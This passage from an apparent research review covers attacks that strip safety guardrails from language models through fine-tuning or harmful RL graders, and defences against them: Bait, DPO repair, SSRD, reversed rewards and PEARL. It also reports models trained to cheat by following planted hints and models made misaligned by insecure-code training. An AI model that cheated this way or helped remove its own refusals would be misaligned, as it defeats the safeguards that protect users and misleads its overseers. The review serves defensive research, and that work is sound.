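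Huang and colleagues propose to test the grader by its behaviour. Their defence, Bait, followed their attack on gpt-oss-20b through a commercial training service. The provider keeps a separate model that answers harmful requests, and slips a few of its answers in among those from the model in training. The grader scores the whole batch without knowing which are which. The provider then compares two averages:

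$$\delta=\text{mean reward of planted answers}-\text{mean reward of the other answers}$$

A grader that rewards harm will score the planted answers higher, so $\delta$ will be positive. The provider then reverses the sign of every reward in the batch, so training strengthens the refusals it was meant to weaken. If $\delta$ is negative, training goes ahead as the customer intended. In both cases, the provider leaves the planted answers out of the update.

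In the main experiment, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned an arithmetic card game while a harmful grader scored some of its other answers. Its harmfulness score after training was 28.6 without the Bait defence and 6.8 with it, the same as before training. It learned the game equally well, with 95.7% accuracy against 91.9%. Bait also worked when the attack used harmful requests from sources that the provider hadn't prepared for. Results varied more on two harder tasks, household chores in a text world and online shopping. Bait cut the average harmfulness score from 59.4 to 14.5 on the chores and from 61.1 to 22.0 on the shopping, but the standard deviations over three runs were 11.5 and 14.0, so some runs must have gone much worse than average.

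Bait missed fewer than 10% of the batches scored by a harmful grader. False alarms were far more common. Early in training it flagged about 75% of the harmless batches, though the rate fell as the model improved. This happened because a model that can't yet do the task scores zero on every answer, which ties with the planted answers' score of zero, and Bait counts a tie as a positive ($\delta\ge 0$). These false alarms did no damage, because reversing the scores leaves them all at zero, and they give GRPO no training signal either way.

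This reassurance depends on the graders in the experiment, which checked harmless tasks by fixed rules. Many real graders give partial credit. If the planted answers to a harmless question were slightly better than a struggling model's own, the provider would reverse real rewards and train its customer's model to get worse. The provider could probably avoid most of this by treating ties as no evidence and acting only on a pattern over many batches. More than nine in ten harmful batches gave a positive result, so a pattern should show up quickly. Some legitimate customers would still trigger the defence, such as a company training a model to write test cases for its own safety filter.

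Huang and colleagues tested Bait on models with up to 8 billion parameters in their own testbed, because they couldn't change how the commercial service trains models. Bait made training take 4% longer and use 47% more GPU memory, mostly to run the extra model. The provider also has to create a model with no guardrails and protect it from theft.

### Repair with preference pairs

A provider that finds a customer's model has lost its guardrails can often go back to the original weights. Realignment is worth doing when the customer's training taught the model something valuable, or when a company wants to use a third party's model and doesn't know how it has been modified.

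After comparing six methods for removing guardrails, Zhang and colleagues tested the same six for repairing them, on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Their main repair data was 950 preference pairs from a public safety dataset, covering 19 kinds of harm. On Llama 3.1, DPO restored safety best, except on models whose guardrails LoRA or QLoRA had removed. It also generally lowered that model's utility, and by more than any other method did. On Gemma 2, utility barely changed. Only the version of Gemma 2 trained with ORPO had really lost its guardrails, and DPO, ORPO, LoRA and QLoRA each partly repaired it.

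DPO had been one of the weakest methods for removal at the same learning rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the data. Removal data pairs a compliant answer with a stock refusal, and imitation works well there. Repair data is more varied, and a model trained by imitation learns the wording of the examples instead of the preference for safety behind them.

There is also a simpler reason, which can be seen in the toy model. Suppose removal has left the model complying with probability 0.90, giving the vague reply with 0.09 and refusing with 0.01. If the earlier DPO moves are applied in the opposite direction, +2 for refusal and −2 for compliance, compliance falls to 0.43, the vague reply rises to 0.32 and refusal rises to 0.26. The share of harmful answers drops by 47 points, whereas moves of the same size raised it by only 25 points in removal, because so much of the probability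 went to the vague reply. That shift towards vague replies weakens an attack but not a repair, since a vague reply is safe. It could also account for some of the lost utility, if the same evasiveness spreads to ordinary questions.

Repair sometimes increased the rate of harmful answers. Some repair methods did this to Llama 3.1 models that IA3 or DPO had only slightly affected, and LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO did it to versions of Gemma 2 that had never lost their guardrails. The repair data probably explains this. The preferred answer in such datasets only has to be less harmful than the other one, so it may still partly comply with a harmful request. Imitating that answer can make a model that refused firmly more willing to comply. DPO is less exposed to this because it uses only the difference between the two answers.

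The choice of data made a large difference even when the method stayed the same. The team repaired an ORPO-trained Llama 3.1 with ORPO, using three datasets in turn. With 500 pairs from an older set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 74% to 63%. The 950 safety pairs did much better. The removal pairs with their two answers swapped worked best, teaching the model to explicitly refuse the same questions that had been used to remove its guardrails. A defender will rarely have the attacker's data but could write plain refusals to a wide range of harmful requests. This result suggests that doing so would be more useful than collecting general preferences.

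### Five rounds of removal and repair

Several people may modify a model in turn once it is on a public platform, so Zhang and colleagues removed and repaired the guardrails of Llama 3.1 five times in a row, using ORPO for both. Utility declined modestly. Removal and repair both became somewhat less effective with each round. With the older preference data, repair stopped working and the share of harmful answers settled at about 77%.

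Repair didn't fully undo the removal of the guardrails, even with the same pairs swapped back and forth. A model that passes a safety test after repair is therefore not the same as one that never lost its guardrails. The rounds used one method on one model, so it is unknown whether DPO or RL would leave similar lasting changes.

Gong and colleagues designed a repair method that aims at a fixed target, which might avoid some of this drift. It is called SSRD (Self-Supervised Representation Defense). Their attack SSRA trains a model to represent harmful requests as it would everyday ones, and SSRD does the reverse:

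$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSRD}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\big(e_i,\,e_i^{\text{orig}}\big)$$

Here $e_i$ is the internal representation of harmful request $i$ in the altered model, $e_i^{\text{orig}}$ is its representation in the original model, and $d$ is the distance between them. Training moves the altered model's representations back towards the originals. The defender needs harmful requests but no answers of any kind. The paper reports that SSRD was the most effective defence for hosted models, even after repeated rounds of removal and repair, but the attacks it tested didn't include RL. SSRD requires the original model for comparison, so it suits a provider better than someone who has downloaded a model of unknown history.

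### Reversing the reward

If RL can remove guardrails by rewarding harmful answers, the natural repair is to reverse the reward. Liu and colleagues did exactly that with the same 64 prompts, giving full marks for a refusal and none for full compliance:

| Model | Attack success | Mean harmfulness (1–5) | Conversation score (1–10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled Llama, original | 29.1% | 2.98 | 7.22 | 74.3% |
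| The same after reversed reward | 0.4% | 1.13 | 6.39 | 73.7% |
| Llama-3 after harmful RL | 96.9% | 4.96 | 7.73 | 80.9% |
| The same after reversed reward | 96.5% | 4.67 | 2.73 | 52.9% |

The reversed reward made the DeepSeek model very safe with minor side effects, but it barely improved the safety of the attacked Llama-3 and ruined that model. Liu and colleagues see a fundamental asymmetry, in that the same 64 prompts that can destroy a guardrail can't restore it.

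The published figures in the last row are inconsistent. If 96.5% of the answers scored 5, the mean would be at least 4.86 even with all the others scoring 1, but the reported mean is 4.67. If the mean is correct, the success rate could be at most about 92%, but the repair failed whichever figure is right.

A lack of variation in the attacked Llama-3's answers is a more likely explanation than the amount of data, since the same 64 prompts were enough for the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model refused often enough for its answers to differ, so RL could reinforce the refusals. After harmful RL, Llama-3 complied fully almost every time, so most groups of answers would tie at the lowest reward. The few groups that differed would mostly contain a slightly less complete harmful answer, and rewarding that doesn't lead to a refusal. An attacker using RL faces the same problem when a model refuses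 consistently.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with results on other kinds of bad behaviour. The team trained Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers, then tried to train the cheating out. GRPO alone failed in a similar way. The model still cheated on 75% of the questions, and its accuracy without hints fell from 47% to 25%. After a short round of SFT on correct answers, GRPO cut cheating to 1.3% and kept accuracy at 41%. The team explains that the SFT gave the model some good answers for RL to reinforce. On the larger gpt-oss-20b, GRPO worked without SFT first.

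So reversed RL can fail when the model produces no refusals to reinforce, and supplying a few through SFT might have rescued Llama-3. Testing this would take little compute. The lack of refusals only partly explains the collapse in ordinary conversation, and unsuitable training settings may also have contributed.

The contrast with DPO's success is harder to interpret because the two studies differed in removal method, repair method, data and settings. Zhang and colleagues used hundreds of written pairs to repair models damaged by SFT or preference optimisation. Liu and colleagues used 64 prompts without answers on a model damaged by RL. DPO might well repair a model attacked with RL, because its training pairs already contain refusals and the model doesn't have to produce one first. Until someone tests this, the evidence doesn't show that damage from RL is harder to undo than damage from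 SFT.

### Making a repair last

Bad behaviour can come back when a repaired model is trained further. He and colleagues compared SFT, GRPO and their own variant, PEARL, on how well the correction lasts, using the same number of prompts and updates for each. They tested the hint-following models and a version of gpt-oss-20b that training on insecure code had made broadly misaligned.

PEARL takes up the idea that safety training is too shallow. In ordinary GRPO, a model that has mostly learned to behave well rarely begins a bad answer, so it gets no practice in stopping halfway. PEARL stores bad answers from the misaligned model, cuts them off at random points and has the model continue from there. It scores only the continuation, and gives a high reward for recovering. These are the results on gpt-oss-20b, in per cent:

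| | Before correction | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, after correction | 29.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| After 18,000 more insecure-code examples | – | 14.8 | 6.3 | under 2 |
| Following planted hints, after correction | 70.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| After 2,000 more cheating examples | – | 35.5 | 36.3 | 21.8 |
| After 6,000 harmless reasoning examples | – | 11.1 | 12.4 | 4.1 |

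SFT and GRPO looked about equally good immediately after the correction, but on the insecure-code model SFT's correction wore off much faster, which a safety test straight after repair would have missed. On hint-following the two were equally fragile, and harmless training alone roughly doubled the cheating under both. PEARL lasted longest in every row, though 2,000 examples still brought back a good part of the cheating. On Qwen3-4B, plain SFT held up better than GRPO after 2,000 examples, perhaps because SFT could target the hints directly.

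This is the closest thing to a matched comparison of SFT and RL as repair methods, but it doesn't include DPO, and neither behaviour involves a loss of refusals. The further training was also all SFT, so the comparison doesn't show whether a correction that withstands more SFT would also withstand harmful RL. The record of defences built against SFT gives some reason to doubt that it would.
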